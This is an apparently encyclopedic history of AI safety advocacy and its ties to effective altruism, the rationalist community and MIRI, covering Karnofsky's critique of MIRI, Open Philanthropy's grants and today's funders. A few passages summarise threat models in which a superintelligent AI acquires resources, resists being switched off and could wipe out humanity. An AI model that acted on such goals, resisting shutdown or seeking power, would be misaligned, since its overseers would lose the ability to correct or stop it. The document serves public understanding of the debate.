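# AI safety advocacy and its association with effective altruism and MIRI: history, evidence and use in policy debate

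## What are effective altruism, the rationalist community and MIRI?

AI safety advocacy is public or political work to promote measures against severe harm from advanced AI, such as laws requiring developers to test their most capable systems before release. Two overlapping communities, effective altruism and the rationalist community, organised and paid for much of the early work on such harm. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. The rationalist community is a network of people concerned with reasoning well. It grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), his research organisation in Berkeley, California.

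In American debates on AI law, critics of a bill sometimes object to its supporters' ties to effective altruism. In 2024 California's legislature considered Senate Bill 1047, which would have required safety protocols from developers of very expensive AI models. The libertarian magazine Reason objected to the text, chiefly because developers would have to prove a negative to a hostile regulator. Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* (2024) also criticized the people behind the bill as "closely tied to E.A. and longtermist funding and organizations". A month later, Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* (2024) named the movement's rich backers, including Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder now in prison for fraud. Critics raised these ties again in 2026 over the federal FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and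 assessments of AI developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, placed that bill in a chain of events for which it blamed "Silicon Valley's Effective Altruists".

This reply seems strange at first, because whether a company should submit to an audit does not obviously depend on what the law's drafters think about charity. To understand why some people find it persuasive, readers need to know what an effective altruist is, and people on all sides of the dispute use the term loosely.

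### From a drowning child to three causes

The movement's ideas grew out of an argument that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer published in 1972. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, he imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He argues that he ought to wade in and rescue the child, because muddying his clothes is insignificant compared with a child's death. Few people dispute this part of the argument. In *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle*, Singer (1997) reported that his students unanimously agreed they would have to rescue the child, even if it meant missing a class.

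Singer uses the pond to illustrate a general principle that if we can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so. He also offers a weaker version, which requires us to act only when the harm is very bad and the sacrifice has no moral significance. Neither version mentions distance. A child dying abroad who could be cured for the price of a suit therefore has the same claim on us as the child in the pond, and anyone who would feel bound to wade in should feel bound to give. The argument depends mostly on the claim that distance doesn't matter. Most people think nearby danger has a stronger claim on them than danger far away, a point conceded in an interview in The New Republic's *What Happened to Effective Altruism?*, while Singer regards that feeling as a leftover of evolution. A reader who thinks nearness matters morally can accept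 the duty to rescue the child in the pond and still reject the duty to give.

The argument is that people should give, but it doesn't cover where. Effective altruism adds the factual claim that charities differ enormously in what they achieve. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others with the same resources. If that is even roughly right, a hundred dollars to a very good charity can do more than several thousand to a poor one, and finding the good one becomes a moral task in itself. GiveWell, which two finance professionals set up in 2007, does this by ranking charities on evidence. Giving What We Can, which the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched in 2009, asks its members to pledge at least a tenth of their income. In his 2026 newspaper column *La guerra equivocada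 de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer cites GiveWell's own figures. Donors have sent more than $2.6 billion to the charities it recommends, and it expects those gifts to save more than 340,000 lives, which works out to about $7,600 a life.

Effective altruism (EA) is the use of evidence and calculation to decide how money and careers can do the most good, counting everyone's interests equally. Its followers mostly work on three causes, which Richard Chappell, a University of Miami philosopher and EA proponent, listed for an AFP explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The first is global poverty, which follows directly from Singer's argument. The second is farmed animals, because many in the movement count the interests of any creature that can suffer, and factory farms hold a great many of them. The third, which Chappell called "the most controversial one", is global catastrophic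 risk, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI.

AI is thus one part of one cause, though a prominent part. Zachary Robinson heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement without directing it. In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), he conceded that AI safety now gets the most emphasis of any cause, but said that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", and that global health and development had for years received much more money. Robinson has an obvious interest in saying so while AI is drawing opposition to the movement, but his claim about money can be checked against grant records.

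### Longtermism

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. People often use the term as a synonym for effective altruism, but effective altruism is the broader project of working out how to do the most good, and longtermism is one contested answer.

Longtermists reason that if a life counts equally wherever it is lived, perhaps it also counts equally whenever it is lived. Far more people may live in the future than are alive today, and an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, threatens all of them. For illustration, if humanity's survival meant that a trillion more people would be born, an action that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives on average, about three times as many as GiveWell credits to all those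 billions in donations. The argument holds even if the loss from extinction is large but finite, although the magazine Reason described longtermists as seeing it as "infinite".

The argument has obvious weak points. One can deny that people who may never exist have claims equal to those of people who do. One can also doubt the inputs, because a trial can measure what a malaria net does but not a one-in-a-million change in the odds of extinction. Many effective altruists share these doubts, and Singer attributes the view that preventing extinction should come before everything else to only some in the movement.

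Worry about AI also does not depend on longtermism. WLRN reported that Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from the AI company Anthropic set off much of the argument of September 2026, wrote that AI could "kill us all in a decade". If he is right, the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act, so refuting longtermism would not by itself refute the case for an AI safety law.

### The rationalists and MIRI

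Members of the rationalist community want to learn to think accurately, which includes weighing evidence, assigning probabilities and noticing their own biases. They gathered online around Yudkowsky's essays and the discussion forum LessWrong. Since the 2000s Yudkowsky has also warned that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, could wipe out humanity. Many of his readers adopted this concern as well as his approach to reasoning.

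The two movements have different founders and aims. Oxford philosophers and people from finance built effective altruism on an argument about duty to strangers. Rationalism began with a self-taught writer in California and doesn't require its followers to give to charity. An effective altruist who has pledged a tenth of their salary to anti-malaria charities may never have opened LessWrong. Many people belong to both movements, however. The Standard says they "overlap heavily in membership and ideas", and an editorial from The Economist, which Hindustan Times ran as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, says effective altruists have "blended" with the online rationalists.

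MIRI is a single organisation with staff and an official position. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, nine years before Giving What We Can existed. For most of its history it did mathematical research on how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. In January 2024 it announced that policy and public communication now came first, and it called for an international agreement to halt progress towards such systems. In a statement quoted by Reason, MIRI said it aimed to "convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". Frontier systems are the most capable ones at a given time.

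Journalists disagree about whether MIRI is part of effective altruism (EA). Reason called it one of the oldest and most influential EA organisations. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide to the factions from the Texas public radio station TPR, names Yudkowsky among the well-known people of the EA movement. The Standard instead treats rationalism as a neighbour of EA, which is more accurate about origins, since MIRI is older than EA. The confusion is understandable, though, because MIRI long aligned itself publicly with the aims of EA. It also took grants of about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020 from Open Philanthropy, the large EA-aligned grant-maker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

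Grouping MIRI with effective altruism affects the debate about bills, because anyone who thinks MIRI speaks for the movement will assume that effective altruists in general want AI development shut down. But effective altruists helped start OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, as the Hindustan Times editorial points out. They did so because they believed that people who understood the dangers should be the ones in control.

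### Who counts as an effective altruist?

Effective altruism has no leader and no body that decides who is a member. The closest thing to a census is a 2024 survey on the movement's online forum. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports its results: about 70 per cent of members lean left, 69 per cent are men, 75 per cent are white, and the average age is 32. The survey describes only those who chose to answer it, and people at the edges of a movement are the least likely to do so.

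Disputes arise over people at the edges of effective altruism (EA). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says that he is not part of EA. The Standard nonetheless calls his personal and professional circle "entwined" with it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later Open Philanthropy, was once Amodei's roommate, married his sister Daniela, and now works at Anthropic, which the siblings founded. The Stanford Review counts looser ties, linking one campaigner to the movement partly because of an account on the EA forum and a talk at an EA conference in 2016. A "tie" to effective altruism can thus mean a conviction, a grant, a former job or a family connection, and some of these are much better than others for predicting what somebody will want from a law.

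### Safety research, safety advocacy and AI ethics

AI safety research is technical work that includes alignment (trying to make AI systems act in line with human values and their makers' rules) and testing systems for dangerous abilities. AI safety advocacy is the attempt to change what governments, companies or voters do about severe harm from AI. People may do one without the other. For example, a researcher may spend a career on alignment without taking a position on any bill.

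TPR instead separates effective altruists from "safetyists", such as the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, on the grounds that effective altruists generally provide the money while safetyists do the research and call for regulation. This distinction fails for Yudkowsky, whom TPR lists as an effective altruist, because he is not a funder and has spent two decades doing research and issuing public warnings. The movement a person belongs to and the kind of work they do are separate facts, and a single list of factions cannot record both.

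Singer did as much as any living philosopher to bring about effective altruism, yet he is neither a rationalist nor an AI safety researcher. The charity he founded, The Life You Can Save, has raised more than $140 million for organisations that work on health, education and poverty. His 2026 column describes the fear of superintelligent AI as something that other members of the movement took up.

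AI ethics is a separate research tradition concerned with the harm that AI already does. Its subjects include biased facial recognition and hiring software, mass surveillance, the exploitation of workers, and the power held by a few technology companies. One of its best-known figures is Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2020, when her employment ended after a dispute over a paper on the faults of large language models. Many in this tradition want strict regulation of AI and reject effective altruism. According to TPR, some of them argue that talk of a hypothetical superintelligence distracts from the harm companies are causing now. Opposing effective altruism is therefore different from opposing AI regulation, although people sometimes use the same slogans for both.

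### "Doomers" and accelerationists

The label "doomer" recurs throughout the dispute. It is a mostly hostile word for a person who thinks AI may well cause human extinction. Opponents of regulation apply it to effective altruists, to rationalists, and often to anyone who asks for a slowdown. Reason wrote of "AI doomers" with hundreds of millions of EA dollars behind them. According to Khaleej Times, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, has spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" made up of organisations with ties to EA.

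Supporters of "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, chose the name to mock effective altruism. They believe companies should develop AI as fast as possible because it will cure diseases and make people richer, and that restrictions mostly delay those gains. TPR distinguishes them from a "tech right", which it says includes Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen. That group also wants AI free of regulation, but it relies more on the argument that China will overtake the United States if the United States slows down. The Trump administration, which named effective altruism as an opponent in September 2026, relies on the same argument.

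The term "doomer" conflates a belief about AI with membership of a movement, and far more people hold the belief than belong to the movement. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63 per cent of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. This is a weaker view than Yudkowsky's, and respondents may not hold it strongly. But few of them can be effective altruists, a group that even the admiring Hindustan Times editorial describes as "not numerous".

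## How did these communities come to lead early work on AI risk?

Three mathematicians described the danger long before anybody called themselves a rationalist or an effective altruist. Alan Turing, who had developed the theory behind the modern computer, said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), warned in the journal Science in 1960 that people who build a machine that acts too fast to interrupt had better be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really want. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, explained how machines could come to far surpass people. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid every human at intellectual tasks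 could design a better machine than humans can. Its successor could do the same again, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Wiener's worry about the purposes given to machines and Good's about runaway self-improvement make up most of the argument that Yudkowsky's institute later became known for. Critics who trace the fear of AI to an internet forum therefore date it about half a century too late. But none of these earlier writers set up a programme of work on the problem, and hardly anyone studied it full time before 2000.

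### Why universities and governments left it alone

For most of that period, computers were too weak to worry anybody. Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s had promised human-level machines within a generation. The programs disappointed, and funders in Britain and the United States cut support in the 1970s. Funding slumped again in the late 1980s. After that, a researcher who warned about superhuman machines would probably have seemed to be overselling the field too.

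Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, pointed instead to how universities divide up knowledge. He could find no academic field that counted as "the locus of relevant expertise". The risks mix technical and social questions, have no direct bearing on any recognisable near-term problem, and don't fall naturally within any branch of computer science, so no department plans to hire people to study them. Governments presumably had a similar gap, since their ministries look after industries and products that already exist.

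Reputation mattered too. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a longer version of the same account, Karnofsky recalled his impression that many people in AI had no interest in the subject or avoided it for fear of appearing unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. Some experts had considered the question in 2009, when the main American association of AI researchers convened a panel on the long-term future of the field. The panel's members were mostly sceptical about an intelligence explosion, but their study was brief and left the subject open to anyone willing to work on it without a university post.

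### From building AI to "friendly AI"

Yudkowsky was 20 when he founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original purpose was to speed up the arrival of AI. He soon came to think this was a mistake, because a machine could be far more intelligent than any person without sharing human values. He called a machine with suitable goals "friendly AI", and the institute began studying how to make one. Researchers now call this the value alignment problem. In 2016, Open Philanthropy examined the institute's record and found that the institute had written about the problem publicly and in depth as early as 2001, when very few others were giving it much attention.

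The institute kept its goal of building AI after it took up safety. According to Karnofsky's account for Open Philanthropy, the institute's staff in the late 2000s seemed to think they realistically might build a general AI themselves, well before anyone else. This was unusually ambitious for a small charity, and it put off some people who might have helped.

The institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005. From 2006 it ran a conference called the Singularity Summit, with funding from the investor Peter Thiel. Few scientists took much notice. Yudkowsky then began to write about reasoning, hoping that people who reasoned better would also see the danger from AI. He published hundreds of essays, first on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and from 2009 on LessWrong.

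The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom pursued the same worries at the University of Oxford, where he founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 and ran it until it closed in 2024. In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, he had already made the longtermist case that utilitarians should above all minimise existential risk. Toby Ord, the co-founder of Giving What We Can, worked at Bostrom's institute, which later shared an office building with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruists in Oxford could therefore hear about superintelligence in person, without reading LessWrong.

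### Why effective altruists took up the cause

Meanwhile, the rationalists were becoming more interested in charity. Karnofsky dates this to 2010, when LessWrong published an article in favour of giving generously and effectively, then held a contest for the best essay on efficient charity. Giving What We Can and the careers charity 80,000 Hours became full-time organisations in 2012, and the term "effective altruism" became prominent the following year.

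Shared membership explains how effective altruists heard about AI risk. It doesn't explain why people who wanted trial evidence for malaria nets should have accepted a cause with no trials at all. Much of the answer lies in the test they used to compare causes, which can be written as a product:

good done per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

Scale here means the good that comes from solving 1 per cent of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1 per cent increase in resources would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar increases those resources. An extra million dollars raises spending by 10 per cent in a field with $10 million, but by only 0.01 per cent in a field with $10 billion. If two such problems are equal in scale and tractability, money does a thousand times as much good in the smaller field. Very few people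 worked on AI risk in 2010, so it scored extremely well on neglectedness. Anyone who accepted Bostrom's reasoning about the future also gave it an enormous score for scale.

The formula gives a neglected problem the same score whether nobody has noticed it or competent people have looked and decided there was nothing there. Karnofsky saw this weakness, and it kept him away from the cause for about seven years.

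### Karnofsky's case against the Singularity Institute

He first met supporters of the institute in 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell. On GiveWell's blog (GiveWell, 2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion". But he did not think the institute was a good place to give. In 2011 he debated this with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. In the published transcript (GiveWell, 2011), Tallinn quotes a Google developer who urged his colleagues to listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

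Karnofsky (2012) published the full critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. It began by restating the institute's argument that somebody might build a machine vastly more intelligent than people within 20 to 100 years. The machine would probably have a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and would act to get the highest score. Humans could not stop it. What humans value is a tiny subset of what such a rule could favour, so the machine would in effect wipe us out unless its makers took great care. The institute therefore concluded that somebody needed to develop a theory of friendliness before the machine arrived.

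Karnofsky's first objection was that the theory would not make the machine safe. He put the chance of disaster from switching it on above 90 per cent, even if the institute had a formal argument that the machine was friendly and 100 of the most intelligent and experienced people in the world had checked that argument. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

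Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the action with the highest score. Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so he expected advanced AI to run that way too. He accused the institute of encouraging agents, which he considered more dangerous. Some people had told him that humans would build agents anyway to get ahead of rivals. He answered that a programmer reckless enough to do so would not use a theory of friendliness either.

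Finally, he doubted that there would be a sudden jump to superhuman AI, and he thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or meaningless. He also thought poorly of the organisation because it had few impressive endorsements, its members claimed superior rationality without the achievements to back this up, and it had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080.

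Karnofsky's critique made two concessions that matter for later disputes. Supporters often told him that the institute deserved money if there was even a tiny chance that it was right. He rejected this argument but added that the institute's leading figures rejected it too, so opponents who describe the case for AI safety as a bet on tiny odds are attacking a position that Yudkowsky disowned. Karnofsky also separated the organisation from the cause. He called reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy and suggested that donors who cared about it set money aside until better organisations appeared. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, replied that the complaints were mostly either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered in clear writing. In 2013 the institute took the name MIRI and turned mainly to technical research.

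### What changed his mind

Karnofsky's 2012 critique rested on his belief that any very important topic would have a community of people with deep, relevant expertise. Since such people did not endorse MIRI, he thought they probably had a strong counterargument that they had not bothered to publish, and he guessed that it was the distinction between tools and agents.

He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began to hear from people who worked in AI. As far as he could tell, there was no unpublished counterargument, and most researchers had never thought about the matter. In January 2014 the project that became Open Philanthropy started a short investigation of the subject. That June he wrote that he was trying to find out whether the lack of activity reflected "justified confidence that action is not needed now".

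In *Superintelligence*, published the same summer, Bostrom argued that a superintelligent system could have almost any goal, that nearly any goal would give it reasons to acquire resources and resist being switched off, and that its makers might get only one chance to choose the goal well. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before its release. According to his Open Philanthropy account, he thought it was very close to what MIRI had been saying for years without much success, but clearer and more careful, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it received a lot of praise, including from public figures. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and no AI researcher he came across used the argument about tools. He had also begun to suspect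 that the argument was wrong, since reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, might make agents easier to build than tools.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity that Tallinn had helped to found, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about the risk. Many of them signed an open letter afterwards. Karnofsky noted that the letter's wording was broad, and he did not read it as an endorsement of Bostrom. The conference mattered to him because representatives of Open Philanthropy had attended with the experts and heard no refutation. By early 2015 he considered the risk real.

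The change was reasonable, but it shows less than it may seem to. Learning that experts have not considered a question removes a reason to dismiss it, but the positive case must still come from the arguments themselves. Karnofsky knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about those arguments than Bostrom and the relevant staff at MIRI, so the largest funder in the field came to rely on the people who had raised the alarm when it judged whether the alarm was justified. He disclosed that he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had come from Bostrom's institute, and that he thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part. Readers may want to be a little sceptical that the part was minor. He also called the importance of the cause "far from a settled case".

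Other effective altruists were also turning their attention to AI. In the summer of 2015 they held EA Global, the movement's main conference, at Google's headquarters. Elon Musk, Bostrom, Russell and Nate Soares of MIRI shared a panel on AI there. Dylan Matthews, a sympathetic journalist who covered the event for Vox, complained that talk of AI was crowding out talk of global poverty.

### The first grants

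After the Puerto Rico conference, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research, and nearly 300 applicants responded to the institute's call for proposals. Open Philanthropy thought the roughly $6 million set aside for the first round would leave good projects unfunded, so it added $1,186,000. The Future of Life Institute (2015) announced in its newsletter that 37 teams would receive about $7 million. One winner worked at MIRI, and many others came from universities such as Berkeley, Oxford, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Open Philanthropy described the competition as the first set of grants explicitly intended to fund mainstream academic work on the subject. The funders wanted university scientists to join the field, which is some evidence against critics' description of it as a closed circle.

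The group of people involved was still small. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, helped review the first round of applications. Daniel Dewey helped run the competition and, as Open Philanthropy noted in a later update, then became its programme officer for AI risk.

In May 2016 Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied the three-part test in public. He rated the cause extremely high on importance, high on neglectedness and reasonable on tractability, and announced that it would be a major priority that year. The money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. These were the main early grants to the organisations in this history:

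| Year | Recipient | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, for its research competition | $1,186,000 |
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 |
| 2016 | Stuart Russell's new centre at Berkeley | $5.5 million |
| 2017 | Future of Humanity Institute | $1,995,425 |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |
| 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 over two years |
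| 2020 | MIRI | $7.7 million over two years |

The 2019 figure comes from Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* and is higher than the roughly $2.1 million first announced. The four grants to MIRI total about $14.6 million, less than half of what OpenAI received in a single grant.

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI despite reservations about MIRI's research. It asked its technical advisers and eight outside academics to review MIRI's best recent work, and Dewey alone spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion,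 whether or not it had made real progress. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year and gave $500,000, partly because it was unsure of its own judgement of such unusual work and partly to recognise MIRI's early writing on value alignment. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as the largest it had received to date.

In the same assessment, Open Philanthropy complained that MIRI had often communicated about alignment in a way that made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid to work on it in case people associated them with MIRI. If so, the early advocates had helped cause the academic neglect that later made their cause look so attractive. Open Philanthropy, MIRI's main funder, also said it considered MIRI part of the effective altruism community, which supports journalists who describe MIRI that way.

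A year later, Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017*, the main reason was one very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction" by an outstanding machine learning researcher. Logical induction is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions, but it now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

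Open Philanthropy had different reasons for its grant to OpenAI. *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that it wanted to be closely involved with one of the few organisations trying to build transformative AI, and thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. It believed that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on safety. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It also disclosed Karnofsky's personal ties to the Amodeis. His housemates Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were both OpenAI researchers and advisers to Open Philanthropy.

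### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

The same networks contributed to the founding of all three companies, in different ways. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had already discussed AI in the comments under Yudkowsky's essays. He and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit that year and used the occasion to meet Thiel, who became one of their first investors. Tallinn also invested. DeepMind's founders had their own scientific ambitions and would have looked for money elsewhere, but in 2010 few investors would listen to people who said they meant to build general AI.

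Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 alarmed Musk. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up fund Y Combinator, had praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog as the best thing he had seen on the topic. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. They and several researchers launched OpenAI that December. The founders' stated fear was the one Bostrom had made respectable, though effective altruists as a group did not found OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy's grant came more than a year later.

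Anthropic had the closest ties to the community, which supplied founders and capital as well as ideas. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with a group of colleagues and founded the company in 2021. One of those colleagues, Christopher Olah, had been among the four technical advisers in the 2016 review of MIRI, as had Dario Amodei. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, worth $124 million, and Moskovitz took part.

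### Did the warnings speed up AI?

A critic writing in Palladium, a magazine about governance, argues that people who warned about superintelligence spread the belief that it was achievable and supremely powerful, and so inspired OpenAI and the other companies whose technology they now fear. Altman made a similar claim in a 2023 Twitter post. He wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate general AI, by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was probably teasing a critic, but he was also describing his own motives, and his 2015 email to Musk is consistent with that description.

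Defenders of the movement can reply that AI would have advanced anyway. Geoffrey Hinton and two students in Toronto made the breakthrough in image recognition that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and researchers at Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Neither advance came from the warnings, and Google had money, data and commercial reasons to continue. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was more than a fifth of what OpenAI has said it raised in donations, but Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019.

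Another reply is that careful people do more good inside the race than outside it. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, makes this argument in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025). He says a leading company can develop cheap safety measures that others may copy, try out policies that regulators could later require, and gather data on what advanced systems can do. The argument depends on whether a cautious competitor makes its rivals more careful or just gives them another company to beat. Karnofsky has an obvious stake in the first answer, and everyone who started a rival laboratory because they distrusted an earlier one could have used the same reasoning.

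The charge seems right about the companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not exist in anything like their present form without the warnings. Whether the warnings also sped up the technology seems uncertain. Nobody can establish whether powerful AI would have arrived a year or five years later without them, because we can't observe how the 2010s would have gone.

Even if the warnings did speed up AI development, that would count against the advocates' judgement but would not make the warnings less plausible. The Palladium writer doubts several premises of the case for danger, and he complains that the advocates defeated their own purpose. He expects them to do it again. He predicts that if they persuade the American government that AI holds the key to humanity's future, the government will develop it for military use instead of regulating it to a halt.

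## How closely is today's AI safety field tied to them?

Most people who work on AI safety today probably joined after the early grants. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, counted about 1,100 full-time workers and estimated that the technical side was growing by 21 to 24 per cent a year, fast enough to double every three or four years. Critics who say that this larger field still belongs to effective altruism may mean that effective altruists pay for it, or that its workers share the movement's beliefs. Some mean only that the people involved know one another. There is strong evidence that effective altruists fund the field, but little evidence about what its workers believe.

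### Money

According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people for the subject) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August of that year alone. Many of these commitments cover several years, so the money is paid out more slowly than the totals suggest.

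Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives figures for the other donors, but many of the figures are Manifund's best guesses. Manifund runs a grant platform and includes itself in the list.

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
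| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Four smaller funders | about $7 million | about $33 million |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 per cent of the listed money in 2025 and will supply about 54 per cent in 2026. The shares are rough because some funders give to one another, so the same dollar can be counted twice. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is also higher than Coefficient's own because it includes all of a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient's own total may be too low, since its description doesn't mention AI policy and it may leave out some of the grants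 closest to advocacy. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* records one grant of this kind, $11.5 million over two years for a Washington think tank.

The donors are less independent of each other than the table suggests. Jaan Tallinn used to be the only funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but in its main 2026 round, $29 million of the $63 million came from Dustin Moskovitz, who already provides most of Coefficient's money. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about $29 million of the fund's $34.3 million 2025 round went to AI, based on how recipients' websites described their work. Tallinn and Moskovitz also both support Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which part-time evaluators advise donors on where to give. Two of the fifteen evaluators are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, which also receives money from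 donors.

Effective altruism's own institutions contribute very little. The Centre for Effective Altruism started the Long-Term Future Fund in 2017, and according to Manifund it gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024. The fund gave only $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August 2026, when a successor opened with about $1 million. People who speak of effective altruist money in AI safety mostly mean the fortunes of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and to a much smaller extent Tallinn's.

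Outside grants from companies and governments look small by comparison. Manifund lists Nvidia's pledge of $250 million worth of computing over five years, $5 million from the AI data company Mercor, and a pooled fund of over £27 million at Britain's AI Security Institute, to which AI companies and philanthropists contributed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes another joint fund, of just over $10 million, that leading developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, could soon become a much bigger donor than any of these, but by November 2026 it had not published a list of its AI grants.

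These sums exclude what companies spend on their own safety teams and what government institutes cost to run. That spending could well exceed all the philanthropy combined, but nobody seems to publish a comparable total. So although Coefficient dominates the funding of independent groups, it is unclear whether it dominates the funding of AI safety research as a whole.

The records are also consistent with Zachary Robinson's statement that effective altruists had for years given much more to global health than to AI. Coefficient directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, and at most about two-fifths of that went to AI safety, even on Manifund's higher figure. His statement will be harder to apply to 2026, when AI alone is due to receive more than $1 billion.

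Individual groups vary widely in how much they depend on this money. FAR.AI, a research group in Berkeley, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that several donors, including Schmidt Sciences, had made the commitments in 2025. But Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* records a single grant of $28.7 million from Open Philanthropy that September. If the total was only just over $30 million, Open Philanthropy promised about 95 per cent of it. BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers, has raised $71 million, 36 per cent of it from a $25.6 million Coefficient grant. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is due to receive more than $70 million from Coefficient over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three. Grants of that size probably make Coefficient the main funder of both, but calculating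 its share would require their full accounts.

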